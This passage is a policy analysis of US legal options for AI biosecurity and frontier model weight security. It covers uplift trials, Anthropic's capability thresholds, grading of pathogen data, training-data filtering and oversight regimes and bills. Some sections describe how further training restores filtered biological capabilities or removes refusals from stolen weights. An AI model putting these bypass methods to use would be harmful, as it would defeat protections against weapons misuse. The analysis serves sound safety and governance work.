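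Congress would need to keep such a crime separate from the existing weapons offence. Lowering the standard for the existing offence would expose biologists as well as AI developers to prosecution, and Congress said in the 1989 Act that it didn't intend to restrict peaceful research. A narrower offence could apply only to frontier developers that ignore a documented danger, but prosecutors would need a definition of dangerous capability precise enough to support a prison sentence.

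## Could the law control biological data and capabilities during training?

Making it a crime to ignore dangerous capabilities would require a reliable way to tell which models have them. Milder duties, such as keeping hazardous data out of a training run or testing a model before it is finished, would require the same. Legislators would also want to know how much practical help models give, because these duties would burden vaccine researchers as well as AI companies. The best public experiment found little benefit, but it used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic is more worried about its newer models.

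### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little or no lab experience spent eight weeks working alone in a laboratory, attempting tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

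Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is almost no evidence of whether AI helps. The AI group looked somewhat better on partial progress. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69 per cent of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group.

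After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI making beginners about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

The trial was too small for a sequence this difficult. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that no difference exists.

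Some of the reasons for the small benefit may not last. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. However, the work was easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

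### What Anthropic reports about its 2026 models

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the very rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too and released it with the same protections.

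"Treating" a model as CB-1 means applying the safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that a beginner could produce a weapon with the model's help. The company's decision therefore doesn't contradict the trial.

In *Claude Fable 5*, the safety report for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic put Mythos 5 below CB-2, its upper threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Finding this risk in a model below the upper threshold suggests that a law with only two steps might react too late.

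Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but criticises the evidence. The decision rested mainly on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. They also found no sign that Anthropic asked anyone outside the company to check its biological and chemical conclusions, although it did so for some other risks. The reviewers had only the public evidence, so their agreement isn't an independent test either.

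Hong and colleagues' trial measured what beginners did in the laboratory using models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic's experts judge what newer models could do for much more capable people, but nobody has published a laboratory trial of that. A legislator who relied only on the existing trial might dismiss a danger that has since grown. Relying only on Anthropic's assessments would mean trusting a company that defines the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results.

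This evidence is enough to justify a duty to test, because testing reduces the uncertainty and leaves useful models in use, but it is a weak basis for prohibiting a general-purpose model outright. The evidence also bears on how a statute should define danger. If the statute referred only to a developer's own thresholds, the duty would change whenever the developer reworded them.

### Grading biological data by danger

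A model's abilities depend partly on its training data, so a law could control the data before any developer gets it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five *biosecurity data levels* for this purpose. The name resembles that of the biosafety levels used for laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
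|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and medicines | Users with approval for a particular project |
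| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance, under the strictest monitoring |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would send their code to a secure system that holds the data, and only checked results would leave. English researchers already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study health records. The environment would also block the export of raw weights from models trained on the most hazardous data. No law now in force bases a duty to secure model weights on the training data, regardless of the developer's size or revenue. The environment would be expensive, since existing ones weren't built for large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for one that small laboratories could use.

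Congress would also create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, to turn the levels into specific rules. Scientists would grade their own data before collecting it. Committees would check the grades by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as recipients of public grants, closing the main gap in the federal research policy. If Congress didn't act, the National Institutes of Health could start with its own grantees.

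The proposal would restrict only new data and leave the vast majority of biological data at level 0. Jassi Pannu, one of its authors, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where downloads are untraceable. Level 1 still looks wider than the word "narrow" suggests, because it could include genetic sequences from any virus that infects animals or plants, which public health and farming laboratories collect routinely. The controls at that level are light, but a small laboratory would still have to maintain accounts and logs.

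There are more fundamental objections to the scheme. It assumes that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the matching ability. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can already predict how well a virus will grow using only its genetic sequence, without the experimental results that the higher levels protect. If that works widely, level 1 data could be graded too low. They would also lift restrictions on a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because doctors and vaccine developers need data quickly, but that may be when the most hazardous new data appears. If only one country adopted the scheme, it would do little, because a laboratory elsewhere could publish the same measurements.

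Support for the scheme is also narrower than some coverage implies. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but according to the paper, they endorsed controls on data in general. They did so at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed limits on genetic engineering.

### Would a ban on training be simpler?

The Future of Life Institute proposed a blunter rule two years earlier. In *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), it asked Congress to ban training on the most dangerous "dual-use research of concern" (legitimate research that someone could easily misuse) and to restrict the use of such research in training specialised models.

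A ban would cover existing data as well as new data. This is its main advantage over the data levels, because much of the worrying material is already in journals and public databases. A ban would also put the duty on the developer, who chooses the training data.

But a developer would have to recognise a forbidden paper, and any summaries, translations and news reports of it, among hundreds of millions of documents. A strict ban would punish honest mistakes, while a ban on only "knowing" use would reward developers for not looking. The government would also have to say which papers it meant, and a public list would direct attackers to them. The data levels avoid much of this trouble by controlling hazardous data at its source, where the scientist who made it knows what it is.

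The two ideas could work together. Data levels would slow the supply of new hazardous data, and developers would have a duty to make reasonable efforts to remove the most hazardous existing data. The value of that duty depends on whether removal works.

### Leaving the data out of a general model

The most detailed public test is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. To avoid creating a hazard, they compared the models on harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge.

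Their filter had two stages. The first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list and cleared the rest, which made up more than 90 per cent of the total. A small AI model then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The proportion should be even smaller for a frontier model, because training a larger model on a document takes more computing power, while checking the document takes the same amount.

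The filtered models had much less knowledge of the target subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. The models also resisted efforts to restore that knowledge with 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million *tokens*, or fragments of text, from the excluded subjects. That was more than ten times as much training as models withstood when their developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

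This last result matters most for security law because filtering training data is one of the few measures that still helps after a model's weights are stolen. A thief can train away the model's refusals, but a model that never learned the filtered material is less useful to steal.

It has clear limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and none of the defences in the study held against every kind of attack. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, though they think an attacker might struggle to find good enough data. Their models were also tiny by frontier standards. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token:

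6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations

That is about 1/4,400 of the threshold in the US state laws. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, and the study can't show whether it would.

The wording of a filtering duty would greatly affect how much training material is removed. In the last phase of training, the word list alone removed 9.4 per cent of documents, but only 5 per cent were removed when a second stage was added. A law that simply listed forbidden words could therefore nearly double the amount of material removed, and some of that material would be ordinary medicine.

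### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Many specialised biological models have a similar design to chatbots, but they learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of text. Evo 2, for example, learns from genomes. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, and the model performed poorly on proteins from human viruses, as Gavi reports in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left out viral proteins and saw a similar drop in performance on tests involving viruses.

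Later tests were less encouraging. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found that further training could restore some of the capabilities Evo 2 had lost, though the effect was modest. The retrained model scored 0.6 at identifying virus variants that escape immunity, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a separate test in which some of the excluded knowledge returned easily and some had never really been removed.

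Several of the people who ran the first test also proposed the data levels, so they favored a particular remedy. The Princeton result makes the finding more credible.

These results look worse than those from *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments used different kinds of models and measured different things, so they can't be compared directly. One likely reason for the gap is that Evo 2's weights and the viral sequences excluded from its training data are both public, so anyone can train the model on them. Excluding data should protect best when outsiders can get neither the weights nor the excluded data. Ordinary security keeps outsiders from retraining a closed frontier model, but protection for an open model depends almost entirely on whether the excluded data is hard to find.

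By restricting new data, the data levels could therefore protect the exclusions developers have already made, as well as slow new models. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black expect exclusion alone to become less effective as AI coding assistants reduce the skill needed to retrain a model. They don't think a retrained Evo 2 would add much danger at present, because other public models already do better at the relevant tasks.

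### Duties during a frontier training run

A law for general-purpose models could start by requiring developers, before training, to screen their data for material on subjects from a confidential government list, remove the most hazardous of it, and record what the filter did. Such records would be new. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. An inspector could run the same filter on a sample of the data and check whether the results matched the records.

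The records should describe the filter and its error rates without keeping all the removed documents together, because a collection of everything a government considers hazardous would be a target for theft. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the data they had filtered out.

Testing would come next, at points fixed before the run starts. The EU's Code of Practice already has its signatories choose such points, but a statute could set them. For example, it could require tests each time the total computation doubles after a run passes 10^25 operations, at the end of pre-training, and before employees use a version without safeguards. A run that ended at 10^26 operations would need only three or four of the tests triggered by doubling. These tests could be short and automated, with human experts joining when a score rose sharply or at the end.

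An early test can be falsely reassuring because an unfinished model may have learned a great deal but still answer questions badly. Testers would therefore need permission to briefly train a copy of the model to bring out its abilities, and enough computing power to do so properly. Criticisms of the Mythos 5.1 assessment suggest other terms for the statute, such as a minimum number of experts and an outside reviewer who can see the unpublished results. Righetti and colleagues would also have testers check whether a general model can help someone build or alter a specialised biological model, which developers don't yet seem to test systematically.

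The required security would then rise with the test result. A law might require protection against criminals and disloyal employees for every frontier run, and against state agencies once a model could replace rare weapons expertise. Because the strongest protections take years to build, a developer would have to prepare for the next level before its model reached it, or stop the run when a test showed that it had. The best argument for having someone else run or repeat the test is that stopping is expensive, which gives the developer a strong reason to test less rigorously.

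The final duty would be to vet the people who use the dangerous version. Anthropic already does something like this with customers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms, and the one for general use has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A training law would extend this to employees, who often get the less restricted version first. They would need a reason for access, and the company would log what they asked the model.

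Vetted access also answers part of the objection that filtering hurts good science. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could leave sensitive knowledge out of the weights and let the model look it up in a restricted database when a trusted user needs it. A vaccine researcher would lose little, and a thief who stole only the weights wouldn't get the database.

Of these duties, screening and testing offer the most benefit for their cost. Screening adds little to the cost of a run, and frontier developers already test their models for biological danger. A duty to stop a run is much harder to justify until the tests are better, because a developer could lose a very large investment on the opinion of a few experts.

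### Small models below the threshold

None of these duties would apply to specialised biological models if the law used only training compute to decide which models to cover. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which transformed protein structure prediction, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost only $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3.

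By a rough calculation, such projects are far from the legal thresholds. The calculation assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Threshold | Where it comes from | Approximate rent for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | President Biden's revoked order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | $140,000 |
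| 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | $14 million |
| 10^26 operations | California, New York and Illinois | $140 million |

At these prices, $50,000 buys about 3.6 × 10^22 operations. That is below even the special threshold for biology, and the threshold in the state laws is nearly 2,800 times as high. The computing power used for leading biological models is growing two to four times a year, according to Righetti and colleagues. At that pace, successors to a model that uses 10^23 operations today would reach 10^26 in five to ten years. By then, cheaper hardware and better methods might let a small model do what a large one does now.

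The EU's duties are also limited to general-purpose models, so a model that only designs proteins could fall outside them, however large it is.

Lowering the threshold for everyone to 10^22 operations would be a poor solution, because it would catch the small research models in *Deep Ignorance* and many harmless projects. The Future of Life Institute proposed covering any model that meets any one of several thresholds, based on computing power, number of parameters, amount of training data, or score on a test of ability or risk. The first three measure size, so a small biological model would fall below them. A test score could catch it, but only if someone runs the test. Righetti and colleagues cite a finding that developers had run biosecurity tests for fewer than 2.5 per cent of biological model releases.

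The type of data is a better trigger. A law could apply to any model trained on level 3 or level 4 data, whether the developer was a frontier company or a doctoral student. The data provider would know who had used the data, so the regulator wouldn't have to search for small training runs. The duties could also be lighter than those for a frontier company. A university would train the model in the secure environment, run a standard test on it there, and get permission before removing the weights.

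This approach depends on data remaining scarce. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological tools will keep needing large datasets, because scientists don't know the underlying rules well enough to write them down. The cost of data also suggests it will stay scarce. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the protein data behind AlphaFold 2 cost about $12 billion, many thousands of times as much as training the model. But they think a small dataset might be enough for some narrow, harmful tasks, and that AI agents could assemble new datasets from facts scattered across published papers.

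A rule triggered by the use of controlled data would not cover a model trained entirely on public data. For those models, the law could require a basic safety test before anyone publishes the weights of a model designed to predict or create viruses. A government laboratory could offer the test free so that universities wouldn't have to pay for it. If the result was worrying, the developer could still share the model with people it had checked. Carter and Butchello of the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed such a system in January 2026, with stricter access for riskier tools (*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, 2026).

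Someone who trains a small model on public data without telling anyone would probably escape all of these rules. For such cases, Righetti and colleagues want mandatory DNA screening as well as data controls.

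## What would a national security standard require, and who would check it?

If a developer's duties depend on test results or the type of training data, someone competent has to check the results and the data. Federal agencies and industry bodies in the United States already check private companies' security in fields from nuclear power to card payments. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares these regimes to identify what a similar one for AI developers would need. It gives their number as seven, but its overview lists eight.

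### Lessons from power grids and hospitals

Most of these regimes exist because market incentives alone led companies to spend too little on security. Mitch and colleagues found that all the regimes depend on four elements: institutional capacity (the legal powers, money and expertise to run the regime), clear security requirements, a way for the regulator to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. Where one element was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

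The electricity grid comes closest to a success. In 1965 a blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. In response, the industry set up a body called NERC to promote common standards, but compliance was voluntary and some companies never fully followed them. NERC asked for stronger legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. The industry still drafts the rules, but federal regulators now approve them and companies face penalties for breaking them. Industry drafting may have made the rules less strict, since a 2019 government review found that the grid's cybersecurity standards didn't fully cover recognised best practice.

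Enforcement has failed most clearly in health records. The federal privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations, and in its early years the health department mostly let them assess themselves. When officials began auditing a sample, they found widespread violations. The department's investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point it had only 60 investigators, roughly one for every 17,000 organisations. Data breaches rose sharply over the same period.

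A regulator for frontier AI would oversee only a few companies, so 60 good inspectors might be plenty. They would be hard to find, because they would need to understand both AI training and the methods of foreign intelligence services.

These lessons are mostly about compliance. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to tell which regimes make companies more secure. They also interviewed 17 people about how the government could help AI developers, but few of the interviewees worked for a developer at the time.

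### Four ways to run a standard

The study sets out four options. Under the first, Congress would make security standards mandatory for developers of high-risk general-purpose models. The second would cover only developers that sell to the federal government, and they would need its authorisation first. Under the third, an industry consortium would certify companies that chose to join. Under the fourth, companies would regulate themselves, with government help such as threat intelligence, simulated attacks and background checks on staff.

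| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and some are debatable. The researchers rate the burden of industry certification as light in one comparison and moderate in another. A light burden may also just mean that the scheme requires little. A consortium with voluntary members can't easily demand expensive protection against foreign states, because the companies that most need that protection could leave.

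The White House could begin authorisation for federal use without Congress. Agencies can already use several frontier models through government-approved cloud services, but that approval doesn't apply the full set of security controls to the systems on which the developer built the model. An attacker could therefore corrupt a model during training, before it reached the approved cloud. The proposal would close this gap by having outside assessors check the developer too. Authorisation would last for a set period, such as two years.

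The highest tier, which covers models that analyse secret intelligence or support military decisions, calls for the equivalent of SL5. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 wasn't yet possible for a model connected to the internet. The government would therefore have to keep such models off the internet, wait several years or grant exceptions. The regime would soon lose authority if it started with exceptions for its most important customers.

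Mitch and colleagues don't recommend a single option, but they think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier models are and whether market incentives are enough. Commercial incentives are already weak, because others would bear much of the harm from a stolen model. That favours mandatory standards for the largest training runs, and the government could still offer the help described in the fourth option. Background checks would be particularly useful for keeping out foreign spies.

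### A developer under the mandatory regime

Suppose Congress adopts the mandatory option and expands the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into a new regulator in the Commerce Department. A developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on a rented cluster would first register the model with the regulator and report the expected number of operations, the type of model and the source of the computing power.

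The number of operations determines the risk tier. This run is in the top tier, which starts at 10^26. Developers in the middle tier, from 10^23 to 10^26, must meet a fixed set of basic security controls and undergo an annual audit. Those in the lowest tier register their models and certify their own compliance with the same controls. These example thresholds are very low. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, so a university laboratory could face annual audits. The lowest tier has no lower limit. Legislators could start the middle tier at 10^25 and drop the lowest one, which would free inspectors for the companies that matter most.

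The developer then looks for weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers, and writes a security plan. Some requirements are prescriptive, meaning the regulator specifies both the control and how to implement it. These could roughly match SL3. Others specify only an outcome, such as keeping skilled state attackers from copying or tampering with the weights, and would aim for SL3 to SL4. The developer chooses how to achieve that outcome and has to convince the regulator that its method will work.

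This mixture of fixed and outcome-based rules suits the state of the field. Fixed rules are easy to check and would be fairly uncontroversial at the lower security levels. But experts still disagree about how to defend against states, so fixed rules for those defences might require the wrong technology. Under outcome-based rules, however, two inspectors may judge the same plan differently.

Inspectors next visit the site. They check who can get into the buildings and systems, interview security staff, researchers and executives, and go through the training process step by step to see whether the company follows its plan. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then carry out a *penetration test*, a simulated attack to find a way in. They might, for example, use a contractor's account to reach a forgotten model checkpoint.

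The regulator issues a corrective action plan with a deadline, which might be 30 days for a critical failure or 90 for a moderate one. If the developer fixes the problem in time, it pays no penalty. Thirty days is a long time to leave a checkpoint exposed, because an intruder can copy one in minutes. A statute should let inspectors order some measures immediately, such as closing a contractor's account, and give the developer longer for work such as replacing equipment.

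Missing the deadline gets expensive. The study's example penalty for the worst violations starts at $10 million and adds $5 million a day. A developer that was 30 days late would owe:

$10 million + (30 × $5 million) = $160 million

Total fines would be capped at a share of annual revenue, perhaps 2 per cent. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the cap would be $400 million, which the fines would reach after 78 days. A start-up with no revenue couldn't be fined, even if it had raised several billion dollars from investors. The cap should therefore depend on spending as well as revenue.

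For repeated or severe violations, the regulator could suspend training or deployment until the developer fixed the problem. Suspension would work on start-ups as well as large companies, and it would matter more than a fine to most developers because they would lose time to their competitors.

The proposal leaves open whether the developer may start training before the regulator approves its plan. Waiting for approval makes sense for security, especially against tampering, because an inspection after the run can't reliably find what someone changed during it. But a slow regulator could hold up the whole industry. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, fell so far behind that some agencies used services it hadn't approved. One compromise would be to give the regulator a deadline. If the regulator missed it, the developer could start training only if an outside assessor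 had confirmed the basic controls.

### What the proposals in Washington would do

As of early December 2026, none of the main federal proposals went as far as RAND's mandatory option. Several would test what a model can do but not how well its developer protects it.

| Proposal | Duty to secure weights | Who checks | Earliest stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | None | Government, if the developer agrees | Shortly before wider sharing |
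| September White House accord | None that is legally enforceable | Outside auditor | Not set by law |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, through the developer's own plan | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Training |
| American AI Security Act | None in itself | NSA | Shortly before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No stated minimum | Registered evaluators | Unclear, but it can block only release or use |

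President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a voluntary review in which a developer may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order states that this framework doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Officials therefore gain no power over a company that refuses to take part, though they may learn a lot from one that does.

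The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble parts of a mandatory compliance regime, but signatories face no legal penalty for breaking the accord itself. The Federal Trade Commission might still act against a signatory that made false public claims about its security.

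#### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make government review compulsory for certain models. Before releasing such a model, or deploying it after a substantial change, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

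The bill targets dangerous capabilities, so it might keep a hazardous model off the market without making it harder to steal. Delaying its release could leave a very capable model on a poorly secured cluster for longer. The NSA might recommend better protection for the weights, but only after the developer had trained the model. If the developer never planned to release it, the review might not happen.

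A developer could deploy its model if the government missed the review deadline. This rule would protect companies from an agency that stops answering, but it also means that staff shortages at the NSA could allow models to be deployed without the mandatory review being completed. The bill would therefore need to fund reviewers as well as set a deadline.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a security standard. Jay Obernolte's July text of the bill, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, as the state laws do. The framework would have to cover cybersecurity for "nonpublic model weights". That term is clearer than "unreleased", the word in the state laws, because it includes the secret weights of a model already on sale. But like the state laws, the provision leaves out training code, research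 methods and data.

The bill also gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set "minimum requirements" for these frameworks, including the part on weights. This short provision might matter more for security than anything else in the bill. The Under Secretary could try to use it to require protection against the attackers at SL3, for example. A developer would probably reply that the provision governs what a framework must discuss, not how strong the defences must be. Congress could settle the dispute by expressly allowing the Under Secretary to set minimum levels of security.

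Coverage is broader than under the state laws. A large frontier developer is one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million in the same period. This definition would include many start-ups below the states' revenue threshold of $500 million a year, but not a company that had spent billions and sold almost nothing.

Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement each year to develop a frontier model, and would owe $10,000 for each day they lacked one. As in New York, the statement would cover matters such as ownership and contacts, not security. Developers would also need an annual independent audit, which, like the one in Illinois, would measure a company against its own framework.

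Companies that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would face a second, more demanding check. They would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their framework was good enough, so a company couldn't pass simply by keeping weak promises. The verifier would report at least every six months and cover internal use as well as products. A company would have 14 days to answer each report, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the answer was adequate.

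Under the bill, security is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is a strange way to measure security, because a very useful model might pass with weak protection even if better protection would have preserved nearly all of its benefits. A verifier could instead ask which attackers the defences should stop and whether they do.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply only while particular security measures were missing, so the Secretary could tell a company to stop training until it had secured its weights. The first order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. The penalty could be $10 million for each day of violation, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. But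 weak security might not count as an imminent risk until a theft was likely, so this is a power for emergencies rather than for enforcing ordinary security.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government wanted to send another letter like its June one to Anthropic for that reason, it would have to make a written finding and, if the company asked, hold a hearing.

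In November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That work happens inside the company before release, so the audits would come closer to development. The report doesn't mention stronger protection for weights.

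#### Anthropic's draft and other proposals

Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review the developers regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Baker Botts' summary mentions no minimum level of security.

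The framework behind the draft would apply to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The spending threshold solves the start-up problem, because a company with no sales would still have to comply if it spent that much on research.

The draft is much more cautious about government power. To block a model's release or use, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency could suspend its release or use. A judge would protect developers against arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in after the government's June letter. A court case seems less useful for a security failure during training, when the regulator might need a checkpoint secured the same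 day.

Senate negotiators have discussed a broader duty of care. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe releases, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The senators hadn't published a text by mid-September. A duty of care would add something the state laws lack, but it should expressly cover how a company stores and trains its models. Otherwise, a developer could argue that its product was well designed and that a theft of the model was a separate matter.

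Other bills deal with narrower problems or go much further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the planned AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. A shutdown might stop a model misbehaving on the developer's own servers, but it wouldn't affect a stolen copy on someone else's. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards with several layers of protection for organisations that use AI agents. Such standards could help developers guard against their own models.

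The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal safety agency. It addresses training more directly than the other bills, but a pause wouldn't secure the weights that companies already have. The AI Cyber Defense Act concerns distillation, which mainly affects models already available to customers, so it would do little to protect models still in training.

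### Who could do the checking

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about protection against foreign intelligence services. Much of what the US government knows about their methods is classified, and an auditor who can't see it may test a company against outdated attacks. But Mitch and colleagues warn that government agencies may lack the expertise to regulate a technology that changes so quickly.

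No single organisation has everything an inspector would need.

| Possible inspector | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Knowledge of foreign states' methods | Intelligence work may make companies wary of giving it access |
| CISA | Experience of testing and advising private companies | Many other sectors to protect |
| CAISI | Existing work with frontier developers | No power to regulate them |
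| Private auditors | Can hire specialists quickly | Usually lack clearances, and the company being audited pays them |

A sensible approach would divide the checking by security level. Private auditors could check the controls up to SL3, which don't require much secret intelligence. The NSA and CISA could test defences against state attackers at the few companies that need them. Both agencies already offer free penetration tests to defence contractors, so the work would be familiar. CAISI, or its successor, could set the requirements and decide what a failed test would mean.

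The Under Secretary's office would need money to write security requirements, license verifiers and read their reports. The FRONTIER Act sets aside none for it, and the fees the act allows would pay only for registration. Without a budget, the office could end up in the same position as the health department's investigators. An earlier draft of the federal legislation would have given CAISI a basis in law and $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later split that draft into separate bills.

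The earlier draft's audit and transparency rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date makes a new law easier to pass, but Congress may not renew it. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical industry's security programme lapse in 2023, and CISA has been unable to enforce the programme's rules since. A developer that expected the same to happen would have little reason to begin a five-year security project.

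Private auditors raise a different concern, because each company chooses and pays its own. The FRONTIER Act would forbid the company and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and would ban payments that depend on the audit's result. An auditor might still be lenient to keep a customer, especially since there are so few. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, which gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but auditors of the annual compliance report don't need such a licence. The temptation would be weaker if a regulator assigned the auditor and paid it with a fee collected from the developer.

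The bill is also vague about the skills auditors need. It requires annual auditors to have experience of employing experts in "the safety of frontier models", but doesn't mention experts in computer security. An expert in testing whether a model gives dangerous answers may know nothing about protecting a data centre, so a security audit would need both kinds of expert.

### What an auditor would need to see

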